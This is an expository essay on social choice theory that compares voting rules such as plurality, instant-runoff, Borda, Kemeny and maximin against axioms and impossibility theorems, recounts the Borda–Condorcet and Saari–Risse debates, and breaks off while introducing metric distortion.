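# Choosing a voting rule when every rule violates some axiom

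## Voting rules, axioms and why they conflict

A voting rule is a procedure that turns a set of ballots into a winner, or into a lottery over winners. When a group has only two options, majority vote works, and Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only procedure that treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds to every gain in support. With three or more options, there are dozens of rules. They can pick different winners from identical ballots, and each breaks some requirement that looks reasonable on its own. Choosing a rule for a parliament or a hiring committee therefore means choosing which requirements to give up. Economists, mathematicians and philosophers study this problem in a field called social choice theory.

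### Ballots and rules

A ballot is what one voter hands in. Depending on the rule, it names one option, marks several, grades every option or ranks them all from best to worst. Most of the theory assumes full rankings without ties. The list of all voters' ballots in one election is a *profile*.

Under *plurality*, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. The *two-round runoff*, which France uses to elect its president, holds a second vote between the top two options unless one wins more than half the votes in the first round. Under *instant-runoff voting* (IRV), which Americans often call ranked-choice voting, voters rank the options. The count eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, transfers its ballots to their next choice, and repeats until one option has a majority.

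In the *Borda count* with m options, a ballot gives m−1 points to its first choice, m−2 to its second and so on down to 0, and the option with the highest total wins. Plurality and Borda are both *scoring rules*, which award a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot. In *approval voting*, each voter marks every acceptable option, and the option with the most marks wins. In *score voting*, each voter grades every option on a fixed numerical scale, and the option with the highest average wins.

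Another family of rules starts from one-to-one comparisons, which anyone can extract from a set of rankings. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in one-to-one majority comparisons, and a rule that always elects it when it exists is *Condorcet-consistent*. It need not exist. If three voters rank A B C, B C A and C A B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Condorcet-consistent rules differ in how they handle such cycles:

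- *Copeland* elects the option with the best record of one-to-one wins minus losses.
- *Maximin* elects the option whose worst one-to-one defeat is the smallest.
- *Kemeny* finds the ranking that agrees with the voters on as many pairs as possible, summed over all ballots, and elects its top option.
- *Ranked pairs* goes through the majorities from the largest down, accepts each one unless it would close a cycle with those already in place, and elects the option that ends up on top.
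- *Schulze* also compares options through chains of majorities (A beats B, B beats C), where a chain is as strong as its weakest link. An option wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

### One electorate, five winners

In *Who Should Win This Election*, Malkevitch (1999) showed students the ballots of 55 voters and asked them who should win. The profile has five options and six groups of voters.

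| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 18 | A D E C B |
| 12 | B E D C A |
| 10 | C B E D A |
| 9 | D C E B A |
| 4 | E B D C A |
| 2 | E C D B A |

The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* applies five voting procedures to the same 55 ballots, and each produces a different winner. The counts are as follows.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 18, B 12, C 10, D 9, E 6 | A |
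| Two-round runoff | A and B advance; B beats A 37–18 | B |
| IRV | E goes out: A 18, B 16, C 12, D 9. D goes out: C 21, A 18, B 16. B goes out: C 37, A 18 | C |
| Borda | D 136, E 134, C 107, B 101, A 72 | D |
| Any Condorcet-consistent rule | E beats A 37–18, B 33–22, C 36–19 and D 28–27 | E |

The approval voting winner here depends on how many options each voter approves, which a ranking doesn't show. If everyone approves only their first choice, A wins. If everyone approves their top two, D wins with 27 approvals to B's 26. If everyone approves their top three, E wins with approval on all 55 ballots.

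Profiles as awkward as this one take some effort to construct. Levin and Nalebuff (1995), in *An Introduction to Vote-Counting Schemes*, recounted 30 British union elections under nine rules, and only plurality and the single transferable vote (IRV when there is one seat) ever gave a different top choice from the rest. They suggest that the rule matters most when voters lack a consensus.

### Borda and Condorcet

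The contest between D and E in that profile is an example of an old dispute in voting theory. An option's Borda score is the total number of votes it receives across its one-to-one contests, so E scores 37 + 33 + 36 + 28 = 134. D scores 136, largely because it beats C 43–12, even though voters prefer E to D by 28–27. A defender of D can argue that a one-vote defeat should not outweigh so much support elsewhere. A defender of E can reply that C has no bearing on whether voters prefer D or E.

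In the 1780s two members of the Paris Academy of Sciences, the naval officer and mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, agreed that plurality was defective but proposed different replacements. In *On elections by ballot*, Borda imagined 21 voters, of whom 8 vote for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. A wins under plurality, even though the other 13 voters all rank A last. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a weaker third. He proposed giving candidates points at equal intervals, since nobody has grounds for placing a voter's second choice nearer to the first than to the third. Condorcet wanted to know how likely a majority is to be right, and treated each one-to-one result as a proposition that could be true or false. In his *Essai* of 1785 he granted that the method of a "celebrated Geometer" was simple, but argued against it with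 an example of 81 voters. A beats B 41–40 and C 60–21, yet Borda's count elects B over A by 109 points to 101. B has 39 first places and 31 seconds, while A has 31 firsts and 39 seconds, so B scores higher than A whenever a first place is worth more than a second. According to Barnett, in *The French Connection*, historians have found no reply from Borda.

Calling this a dispute slightly overstates the record. Condorcet and Borda belonged to rival camps in science and politics, but Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784*, finds no evidence of an open exchange between them. He reconstructed the sequence of events from the Academy's minutes. Condorcet announced his book on 14 July 1784. A week later Borda read his memoir and claimed to have presented its ideas in 1770, though no trace of that presentation has been found. Condorcet, who edited the Academy's proceedings, added the memoir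 to the volume for 1781, which was then in press, and so gave it a misleading date. The disagreement has lasted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among the modern advocates of the Condorcet winner, and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among those of the Borda winner.

### The main axioms

An *axiom* is a requirement on voting rules, and a rule violates it by failing on even one possible profile. A few axioms are close to the definition of a fair vote. *Anonymity* means the result does not depend on who cast which ballot, and *neutrality* means it does not depend on the options' names. *Unanimity* means y cannot win if every voter ranks x above y. Even anonymity and neutrality together rule out a single winner on some profiles. In the three-voter cycle above, the ballots favour no option over another, so a tie-break must favour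 a voter or an option, or choose at random.

Condorcet-consistency is itself an axiom, and it matters for stability. If a rule does not elect the Condorcet winner when one exists, a majority would vote to replace the result with that alternative. In the 55-voter profile, 28 voters prefer the Condorcet winner to D.

*Monotonicity* means that raising the winner on some ballots never makes it lose. IRV violates this axiom, so an option can lose by gaining supporters, as the example with 55 voters shows. C wins under IRV on the original ballots. Suppose ten of the eighteen A voters move C from fourth place to first and leave the rest of their order unchanged. C now has 20 first choices and A has 8. The count eliminates E, then A, then B. Most of those ballots transfer to D, and D beats C 33–22.

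*Participation* means that a voter never gets a worse result by casting a sincere ballot than by staying home. IRV violates this axiom. If the twelve voters who rank B first all stay home, the count eliminates B, E and C, and D beats A 25–18. Those twelve prefer D to C, who wins if they vote honestly, so they get a worse result by voting. This is called the *no-show paradox*.

*Reinforcement* requires that if two separate electorates choose the same option, the combined electorate chooses it too. Under a rule that fails it, an option can win in every district and still lose when all the votes are counted together. All scoring rules satisfy reinforcement, but no Condorcet-consistent rule does. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses only nine voters.

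*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) applies to rules that output a full collective ranking. It requires the collective ordering of two options to depend only on how voters order those two, so that a hopeless third option can't decide between serious ones. Borda fails it in the 55-voter profile. If every voter moves C to the bottom of the ballot without reordering D and E, E overtakes D, 153 to 148. A course handout from the University of Wisconsin–Madison shows a similar effect for plurality. If C withdraws, B has 22 first choices and passes A.

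A narrower, related axiom is *independence of clones*. Clones are options that every voter ranks next to each other, and the axiom requires that adding or removing one not affect whether the winner comes from that group. Otherwise a party could win by running duplicate candidates, or lose because two similar candidates split its vote, as Borda's athletes did.

The last axiom is *strategyproofness*, which means that no voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Without it, ballots become a less reliable record of opinion, and voters who know the polls and how the votes are counted gain an advantage over those who vote sincerely. In the Borda count above, one of the twelve voters with the ranking B E D C A can change the winner by submitting E B C A D instead. D drops to 134 points and E rises to 135, so that voter gets their second choice instead of their third.

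### Three theorems that force a choice

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known result in 1951. It concerns procedures that turn every profile of rankings into one collective ranking. With three or more options and at least two voters, no such procedure satisfies all of the following:

- it works for every possible profile;
- it ranks x above y whenever every voter does;
- it satisfies IIA;
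- it has no dictator, a single voter whose preference between any two options always becomes the collective one.

Most theorists respond to Arrow's theorem by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which is a very strong demand. The theorem does not cover approval and score voting because their ballots are not rankings. Under these rules, a third option does not affect the totals of the other two if voters keep their grades fixed when options are added or removed, but that is a substantial assumption.

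The second theorem also applies to rules that use grades. Gibbard (1973) proved it in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2023) states it for rules that always return exactly one winner and under which each of three or more options wins on some profile. If such a rule is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, it is a dictatorship. Gibbard's own version covers any kind of ballot, as long as chance plays no part. Rules that use chance can be strategyproof without being dictatorships. If an official draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice, nobody gains by lying, but an option with 2 percent support wins 2 percent of the time. For ordinary rules, the theorem guarantees that a voter can gain by misreporting on some profile, but it doesn't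 show how common such profiles are.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more options and enough voters, no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies participation. His proof needed 25 voters. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) showed that the exact threshold is 12. They encoded the question as a logical formula, ran a solver on it, and extracted a proof that a person can check. For four options and up to 11 voters, the solver constructed a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation, so a small committee can have both. Familiar rules violate participation with fewer voters, maximin from seven and Kemeny from four, however they break ties. With three options, maximin with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies participation for any number of voters, so the two axioms no longer conflict.

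So with a large electorate and four candidates, a voting rule can guarantee that the Condorcet winner is elected or that honest voting never backfires, but not both. IRV guarantees neither. That alone does not rule it out, because a rule may fail both tests rarely and do well on others.

### Weighing one violation against another

A voting rule either satisfies an axiom or violates it, so a rule that violates an axiom on one profile in a billion is classed with a rule that violates it on one in three. Grossi (2021) also cautions, in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, that "no axiom can really be considered unquestionable". Choosing a rule therefore requires considerations beyond the axioms, each with its own kind of evidence.

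The simplest measure is how often a violation happens. Researchers estimate this by simulating electorates or recounting real ballots. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025), for example, counts the violations under five versions of the Borda count in 421 American ranked-choice elections from 2004 to 2023. Simulations can cover any number of elections, but their results depend on assumptions about voters. The problem with real ballots is that people filled them in knowing which rule was in force and which candidates had chosen to run.

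Two rules can violate the same axiom with different severity. In the 55-voter profile, plurality elects A, who loses to every rival and whom 37 voters rank last. Borda elects D, who loses one contest by one vote. Both results violate Condorcet-consistency, but few people would call them equally bad. Worst-case proofs bound how poor a rule's winner can be, and simulations with numerical utilities estimate how poor it is on average.

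Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that every non-dictatorial voting rule with at least three possible winners can be manipulated, so rules can only be compared by how vulnerable they are. Researchers compute the share of preference profiles in which a voter or group could gain by voting insincerely, model what happens when everybody votes strategically, and observe how people vote in experiments. Experiments matter because an opportunity for manipulation does little harm if nobody notices it.

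Simplicity covers both marking a ballot and counting it, and the evidence for it includes spoiled ballots, skipped rankings and the time taken to reach a result. Simplicity may explain more about which rules are used than any theorem does, since plurality, arguably the easiest rule to understand, remains by far the most common.

Legitimacy means that people, including the losers, accept the result as theirs. Researchers study it by asking people directly in surveys and experiments, and by looking at which rules lasted and which were repealed. But a rule can survive or fall for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Levin and Nalebuff observe that people tend to judge a voting system by its likely effect on the status quo, and that those in power got there under the existing system.

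## Proofs that single out one rule, and the geometric case for Borda

Arrow's theorem shows that no procedure satisfies a certain list of axioms. If the list is weaker, some procedures satisfy it, and sometimes exactly one does. A theorem that proves this is a *characterization* of that rule. The proof has to show that the rule satisfies the axioms, which is usually routine, and that no other rule does. Anyone who accepts the axioms must then accept the rule, so anyone who dislikes the rule has to say which axiom they reject.

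May's theorem on majority rule with two options is the model for the rest. Its axioms are anonymity, neutrality and *positive responsiveness*, which means that if x wins or ties and a voter then shifts towards x, x wins outright. By anonymity, only the number of votes on each side matters. If x and y have equal numbers, swapping their names leaves the totals unchanged, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to swap too, so it must be a tie. If x has more votes than y, the result would be a tie without the surplus x voters. If those voters are then added one at a time, positive responsiveness makes x the sole winner from the first of them onwards, so the rule must be majority rule.

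With three or more options, the rule that the axioms single out depends on what a ballot can contain, so designing the ballot is part of choosing the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2006 result by Robert Goodin and Christian List that May's axioms characterize plurality if each ballot names a single option, and that a slightly modified set characterizes approval voting if a ballot can name several.

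### Adding electorates together

Reinforcement has been the most productive axiom for ranked ballots. In its full form, it requires that if two separate electorates have some winners in common, the combined electorate elects exactly those common winners. In 1975 H. Peyton Young proved that a rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and *continuity* if and only if it is a scoring rule. Continuity means that enough copies of one electorate outweigh any other fixed electorate, though the other electorate may still break ties.

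The proof is geometric. By anonymity, a profile is a list of how many voters hold each ranking. Three options have six possible rankings, so a profile is a point in six-dimensional space. By reinforcement, adding two profiles that x wins gives a third that x wins, so the region where x wins has no dents or holes. Flat boundaries can therefore separate the regions of different options. A flat boundary is a linear equation in the six numbers, which amounts to giving each option a fixed number of points for each ranking. Neutrality makes the points depend only on the option's position in the ranking. Continuity excludes rules that break ties with a second scoring rule, such as plurality with Borda as the tie-breaker.

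Anyone who accepts Young's axioms has to give up Condorcet-consistency, as a small profile shows. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) describe five voters with the rankings ABC, ABC, BAC, BCA and CAB. A beats B and C by three votes to two each. But A and B each have two first places, two seconds and one third, so every scoring rule gives them the same total and none can elect A alone.

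Young had already singled out Borda in 1974 with an axiom called cancellation, which requires all options to tie if every one-to-one contest is a tie. Suppose a scoring rule gives 1 point for first place, s for second and 0 for third. If one voter ranks the options ABC and another ranks them CBA, every contest is a tie. A and C get 1 point each and B gets 2s, so all three tie only if s is one half, which makes the rule Borda.

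Approval voting has a characterization with a proof short enough to give in full. It goes back to Peter Fishburn in 1978, and Carlos Alós-Ferrer trimmed the list of axioms in 2006. Three are enough:

- reinforcement;
- *faithfulness*: if there is only one voter, the options on that voter's ballot win;
- *cancellation*: if every option has the same number of approvals, all options win.

The first step is to show that only the approval totals matter. Suppose two electorates, P and Q, have identical totals. Let P\* contain an opposite ballot for each ballot in P, approving exactly the options the original leaves out. Then P and P\* together give every option the same total, and so do Q and P\*. In the combined electorate of P, Q and P\*, the ballots in Q and P\* tie every option, so by reinforcement the winners are those of P. The ballots in P and P\* also tie every option, so the winners are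 also those of Q. Hence P and Q have the same winners. The second step replaces the original ballots with nested ballots that give the same totals. The first ballot approves every option with at least one approval, the second approves every option with at least two, and so on. By faithfulness each ballot elects the options on it, and by reinforcement the winners are the options on all of the ballots, which are those with the most approvals.

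Young and Arthur Levenglick used reinforcement in 1978 to characterize Kemeny. No Condorcet-consistent rule that returns only winners satisfies reinforcement, so they let the rule return whole rankings and applied the axiom to those. Their other axioms are neutrality and a condition on neighbours, which says that if a majority prefers x to y, then y cannot stand directly above x in the collective ranking. Reinforcement again leads to a linear score, this time for each possible collective ranking. The condition on neighbours fixes how the score changes when two adjacent options swap places, because the majority on that pair has to decide which order scores higher. Such swaps can turn any ranking into any other, so a ranking's score has to be Kemeny's count, the number of votes that agree with the ranking, summed over all pairs.

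Reinforcement for rankings does not guarantee reinforcement for winners, as another profile from Brandt and colleagues shows. In one electorate, the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB have two voters each, and Kemeny returns all three as tied. In another, two voters have ACB and one has CAB, and Kemeny returns ACB. A tops a winning ranking in both electorates. Among all nine voters, however, C beats both A and B by five votes to four, so Kemeny puts C first. The two electorates share a winning option but no winning ranking, so the axiom does not apply. Nurmi (2010), in *Applied Social Choice*, accordingly lists Kemeny as failing reinforcement when used to choose a winner. When a group combines votes from several districts to choose one winner, the theorem does not guarantee that an option winning in every district will win overall.

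### Borda from a weaker independence axiom

The economist Eric Maskin starts from Arrow's axioms instead. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) argues that IIA is stricter than it needs to be to stop spoilers, because it also forbids a rule to consider how strongly voters prefer one option to another. Suppose 45 percent of voters rank x z y and 55 percent rank y x z. In Borda points per hundred voters, x beats y by 145 to 110. If the first group moves z to the bottom and ranks x y z, y wins by 155 to 145. No voter has changed their mind about x and y, so IIA forbids the switch. But z was not a spoiler, since no voter ranked it first, and its position on the first group's ballots is some evidence of how strongly they prefer x to y.

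Maskin makes the idea of evidence exact. Imagine an observer who knows nothing about the options, so that any assignment of utilities to x, y and z is as likely as the same utilities in another order. Suppose the three utilities are high, middle and low. If z lies between x and y, the gap between x and y is the whole distance from high to low. Otherwise, it is only part of that distance. So a voter who puts z between x and y has, on average, a stronger preference between them. Under Maskin's *modified IIA*, this is the only evidence of strength a rule may use, so the collective order of x and y must stay the same if each voter ranks them the same way and keeps the same number of options between them.

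Modified IIA is weaker than IIA but still rules out the familiar spoiler effect. In one of Maskin's examples, 40 percent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality. If the 25 percent moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would win with 60 percent. No voter ranks Rubio between the other two in either case, so modified IIA requires the order of Trump and Kasich to stay the same. Plurality reverses it and so violates the axiom. IRV violates it in a similar example.

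Maskin proves that a continuous rule for collective rankings satisfies modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and a mild form of reinforcement on every profile if and only if it is Borda. This form of reinforcement requires only that when separate populations produce the same complete ranking without ties, its top option stays on top when those populations are combined. A special case shows a central idea of the proof. Suppose every voter has the ranking ABC, BCA or CAB, and let b be the share with BCA. The other two groups place A directly above B, while the BCA voters place B above A with C in between, so by modified IIA the collective order of A and B depends only on b. When each ranking has a third of the voters, symmetry forces a three-way tie. A and B therefore tie whenever b is one third, however the other voters divide. By positive responsiveness, A is ahead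 if b is smaller and behind if it is larger. Borda has exactly this threshold, since A's lead over B is 1 − 3b points per voter, whereas the threshold under majority rule is one half.

Maskin's theorem assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, recover the result for finite electorates by adding an axiom that prevents small changes in preferences from having too large an effect. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that with more than three candidates and finitely many voters, Borda is the only rule that satisfies modified IIA and unanimity and treats all voters equally and all candidates equally. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, shows that three candidates are an exception by constructing rules that satisfy modified IIA and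 other sensible criteria but are far from Borda. So the theorem is fairly robust, though with three candidates it depends more on the supporting axioms than their mildness suggests.

### Condorcet rules with three candidates

Participation has proved more useful than reinforcement for defenders of Condorcet. Brandt and colleagues show that, with three candidates, a version of maximin satisfies reinforcement for up to seven voters, but no Condorcet-consistent rule does for eight or more. Maximin can satisfy participation with three candidates. If doubling every ballot never changes the result, any Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation can elect only maximin winners, so these rules can differ only in how they break ties among those winners.

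An election with nine voters shows how the argument works. Four have the ranking ABC, three BCA and two CAB. A beats B 6–3, B beats C 7–2 and C beats A 5–4, so there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation elects C, and then four voters with the ranking CBA join. C is their favourite and was already winning, so by participation C has to keep winning. But B now beats both A and C 7–6, so the rule has to elect B. The rule therefore cannot have elected C in the original election. Suppose it elected B instead, and two voters with the ranking BAC join. A then beats both B and C 6–5, so the rule has to elect A, which again violates participation. Only A is left, and A is the maximin winner because its worst defeat is by a single vote. For some other cycles, the proof has to double the electorate before adding voters.

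With three candidates, maximin coincides with Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze, so the theorem supports all four equally. The rules can differ once there is a fourth candidate, but by Moulin's theorem none of them then satisfies participation in large electorates.

### How much a characterization proves

Plurality, approval voting, Borda, Kemeny and maximin all have theorems of this kind, but a group can use only one of these rules. A characterization moves the disagreement from rules to axioms, which is progress if the axioms are easier to judge than the rules. May's axioms clearly are. Other axioms are harder to judge, and an author who wants a particular rule can look for axioms until one fits. The three-candidate results illustrate the risk. Maximin, leximin and Nanson differ only in how they handle ties. Leximin breaks maximin ties by comparing the second-worst results, and Nanson repeatedly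 eliminates options whose Borda score is average or worse. Continuity singles out maximin, and positive responsiveness singles out leximin. Nanson fails positive responsiveness, so its theorem uses a weakened version that Nanson satisfies. This is sound mathematics, but nobody would choose among the three rules because of it.

Maskin's axiom is open to the same suspicion. On any one ballot, x's lead over y in Borda points is the number of options between them plus one, so modified IIA allows a rule to use exactly the information that Borda uses. But Maskin derives the axiom from an argument about utilities that doesn't mention Borda. That argument is good when an observer knows nothing about the options, but weaker when the observer can see that two of the options between x and y are nearly identical.

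A second difficulty is that axioms are all-or-nothing. Schmidtlein (2022), in *Voting by Axioms*, suggests treating an axiom as a bundle of separate conditions. For example, one might insist on electing the Condorcet winner when its majorities are large but care less when they are narrow. Measuring this partial satisfaction requires more than proofs, and usually a model of the electorate.

Another problem with counting axioms is that a simple count gives them equal weight. Nurmi tabulates twelve procedures against nine criteria. The entries for six of the procedures are below.

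| Criterion | Kemeny | Copeland | Borda | Plurality | Approval | IRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elects the Condorcet winner | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Never elects an option that loses every one-to-one contest | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Elects an option that most voters rank first | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Unanimity | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
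| Reinforcement (choosing a winner) | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A winner still wins if other options withdraw | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| IIA | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Immunity to the no-show paradox | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The entries don't support Nurmi's claim that only Kemeny is left if all the criteria are equally important. Kemeny, Copeland, Borda and plurality satisfy five criteria each, although plurality can elect an option that a majority ranks last. Nurmi gives six marks to Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. But the mark for immunity to the no-show paradox is wrong, because Moulin's theorem shows that no Condorcet-consistent rule is immune, and Nurmi's own paper contains a counterexample. Correcting the mark leaves Black's rule tied with the other four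 at five.

Editing the list easily breaks the tie. A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner automatically elects an option that most voters rank first, so including the third criterion counts one property twice in favor of Condorcet rules. Without it, Borda leads with five and the others have four. Nurmi also remarks that reinforcement has no practical bearing on a committee, which counts all its ballots together. Without that criterion too, Borda is again tied with Kemeny, Copeland and Black, at four. The theorems are the same throughout, and the scores change only with opinions about which criteria to include.

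Defenders of the axiomatic method can reasonably reply that comparing rules doesn't require adding up the criteria each one satisfies. Nurmi's own proposal starts by discarding every rule that another rule dominates, meaning that the other satisfies all the same criteria and at least one more, and this step requires no weights. On this list Kemeny dominates maximin, IRV and the two-round runoff, but not Borda. Defenders can also justify all-or-nothing axioms on the ground that groups usually adopt a rule before they know which elections it will have to decide. A proof covers all of those elections, while an estimated failure rate covers only electorates like the ones in the estimate. Maskin answers the charge of cherry-picking by arguing that nearly every rule in use satisfies the other axioms in the theorem. The argument for Borda over the usual alternatives therefore depends on modified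 IIA alone, so critics know which axiom to dispute. Schmidtlein adds that officials owe voters an explanation of why their rule decides well, and that an intuitive principle is easier to explain than an algorithm.

### Saari's cancelling argument

The mathematician Donald Saari has made the most ambitious case for Borda, one that relies less on axioms. He splits a profile into parts and argues that the parts where voters' opinions balance should cancel, leaving the remainder to decide the election.

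With three options, two kinds of group look balanced. One is a pair of voters with opposite rankings, such as ABC and CBA. The other is a cyclic triple, ABC, BCA and CAB, in which each option is first, second and last once. Every scoring rule treats a cyclic triple as a tie, but only Borda also treats an opposite pair as a tie. Rules based on one-to-one majorities treat the opposite pair as a tie, but the triple adds a vote to the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A. Borda therefore cancels both kinds of group, and no other scoring rule or Condorcet-consistent rule does. Once both are removed from the six numbers that describe a profile, all the scoring rules and the majority comparisons agree about what is left. Saari concludes that their disagreements come entirely from groups of voters who should have had no effect.

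Condorcet's example of 81 voters, in which A is the Condorcet winner and B the Borda winner, contains eleven cyclic triples. Ten have the form above, and one runs in the opposite direction (ACB, CBA, BAC).

| Ranking | Voters | In cyclic triples | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| BAC | 29 | 1 | 28 |
| BCA | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| CAB | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| ACB | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CBA | 1 | 1 | 0 |

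Each triple gives three Borda points to every option, so removing all eleven lowers B's total from 109 to 76, A's from 101 to 68 and C's from 33 to 0. The remaining 48 voters all put C last and prefer B to A by 28 to 20. Saari challenges Condorcet's supporters to explain why these voters should lose their choice when 33 others arrive whose rankings, taken together, favour no option.

Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, reaches a similar split with a method from electrical circuit analysis. The options are nodes, and the net majorities are currents between them. In Condorcet's example the current is 1 from A to B, 57 from B to C and −39 from C to A, because A beats C by 39. These sum to 19 around the loop, so a current of 6⅓ circulates through each link. Subtracting it removes A's one-vote majority over B and leaves B ahead of A by 5⅓, A ahead of C by 45⅓,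 and B ahead of C by 50⅔. These leads are exactly two thirds of the differences in Borda points.

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki turned the idea into a theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, no Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee that a winner still wins after cyclic triples join the electorate. This is close to the clash between reinforcement and Condorcet-consistency, with the cyclic triple as the second electorate. Because every Condorcet-consistent rule has this problem, an opponent of Saari has to deny that cyclic triples should cancel.

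### Risse's objection

The philosopher Mathias Risse denies this. In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, Risse (2005) defends Kemeny's rule, which he calls "the Condorcet Proposal", as the natural extension of majority rule to several options. He points out that Borda measures the support each option has across the voters' rankings, while Kemeny measures the support each complete ranking has across the one-to-one votes.

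This matters for the cyclic triple, which is balanced between options but not between rankings. The voters ABC, BCA and CAB cast nine pairwise votes, three on each pair. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each agree with five of these votes, while the other three rankings each agree with four. For someone looking for the best-supported ranking, the triple is therefore evidence for three of the six possible rankings, and cancelling it discards that evidence. In Condorcet's example, including that evidence changes the result. The 48 remaining voters favour BAC over ABC by eight pairwise votes, but the 33 cancelled voters favour ABC over BAC by nine, so ABC wins 170 to 169.

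The objection also works without collective rankings. Of the 33 cancelled voters, 21 prefer A to B and 12 prefer B to A. This is the only contest that matters, and if C withdrew, their votes would give A a majority of 41 to 40. A voter whose ballot was cancelled against two others could fairly ask why, if one of those two agreed with them about A and B.

Saari replies that separate pairwise votes lose information. Suppose two voters irrationally prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a third has the reverse cycle. Their pairwise tallies match those of the rational voters ABC, BCA and CAB, two to one on each pair. A method that uses only these tallies can't distinguish the two electorates, and Saari thinks the apparent evidence in a cyclic triple results from this loss of information. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) makes the same argument for a general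 audience. In Saari's view, the full rankings show that the triple is a perfect tie, and only splitting them into pairs hides this.

Risse accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion. The argument works against a naive majority rule that chains together the results of pairwise votes, which sometimes produces a cycle and no decision. Kemeny's rule always returns at least one ranking, whether or not the voters have consistent ones, and Risse sees no fault in that. Nurmi thinks that cyclic preferences can make perfect sense for an individual. Risse began the exchange with a 2001 paper, and Saari replied in the journal *Ethics* in 2003, but neither persuaded the other. In *Democracy and Social Choice* (2003), Risse writes that Saari judged his claims to range from questionable to wrong.

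I think the disagreement rests on whether voters are being asked to assess options or to settle comparisons between them.

 

Three ballots that together place every option first, second and third once are a tie if the aim is to find the option with the best overall standing, but not if the aim is to find what a majority thinks of A against B. Theorems can't settle which aim is right, because each side's theorems assume its own.

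Condorcet's idea that votes are evidence about a correct answer does not settle the choice between Kemeny and Borda either. Suppose each voter is somewhat more likely than not to judge a pair correctly. Risse cites work by Young showing that Kemeny then finds the ranking most likely to be right. But if voters are only slightly better than chance, the Borda winner is the single option most likely to be the best. Risse concludes that both rules are reasonable, so some people lose elections they would have won under an equally defensible rule. He calls this the multiplicity thesis.

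One could try to settle the matter by measuring how far each rule violates the other's principle. Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, define the cost of majority rule as the Borda winner's lead over the majority winner, divided by the Borda winner's score. The cost of Borda is the margin of the majority it overrides, divided by the number of voters in that majority. In Condorcet's example, the cost is 8/109 (about 7 percent) for majority rule and 1/41 (about 2 percent) for Borda. Averaged over possible profiles, however, majority rule has a lower cost than Borda, and plurality has a lower cost than majority rule, a ranking that few specialists on either side would accept. The method gives the two principles equal weight, so it assumes an answer to the question that divides Saari and Risse.

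Proofs show that no rule can elect every Condorcet winner and also respect agreement between districts, and that Borda will sometimes overrule a majority. Whether a group should accept that from Borda depends on what the vote is for and on how people will fill in their ballots. For example, Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, grant that Borda always produces a winner and takes account of how strongly voters feel. But they recommend a Condorcet method for political elections, because under Borda a candidate's supporters can gain by insincerely ranking the closest rival last.

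## Worst-case guarantees from ranked ballots alone

Voting rules can be judged by how far they can fall short of a numerical goal instead of by axioms, an approach computer scientists have used since 2006. The best-developed version, from 2015, treats voters and options as points in a space where distance represents disagreement. Each voter ranks nearer options above farther ones, and the best option has the smallest total distance to the voters. Because ballots contain only rankings, a rule may not choose that option. A rule's *metric distortion* is the largest possible ratio of its winner's total distance to the best option's.

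Formally, let d(v, x) be the distance between voter v and option x. Distances are never negative, are the same in both directions, and satisfy the *triangle inequality*, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. They are *consistent* with a profile if d(v, x) ≤ d(v, y) whenever v ranks x above y. The cost of x is the sum of d(v, x) over all voters. The distortion of a rule is the largest value that

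cost of the winner ÷ lowest cost of any option

can take over every profile and every consistent set of distances. For a rule that uses chance, the numerator is the expected cost. A rule with distortion 1 would always elect the best option.

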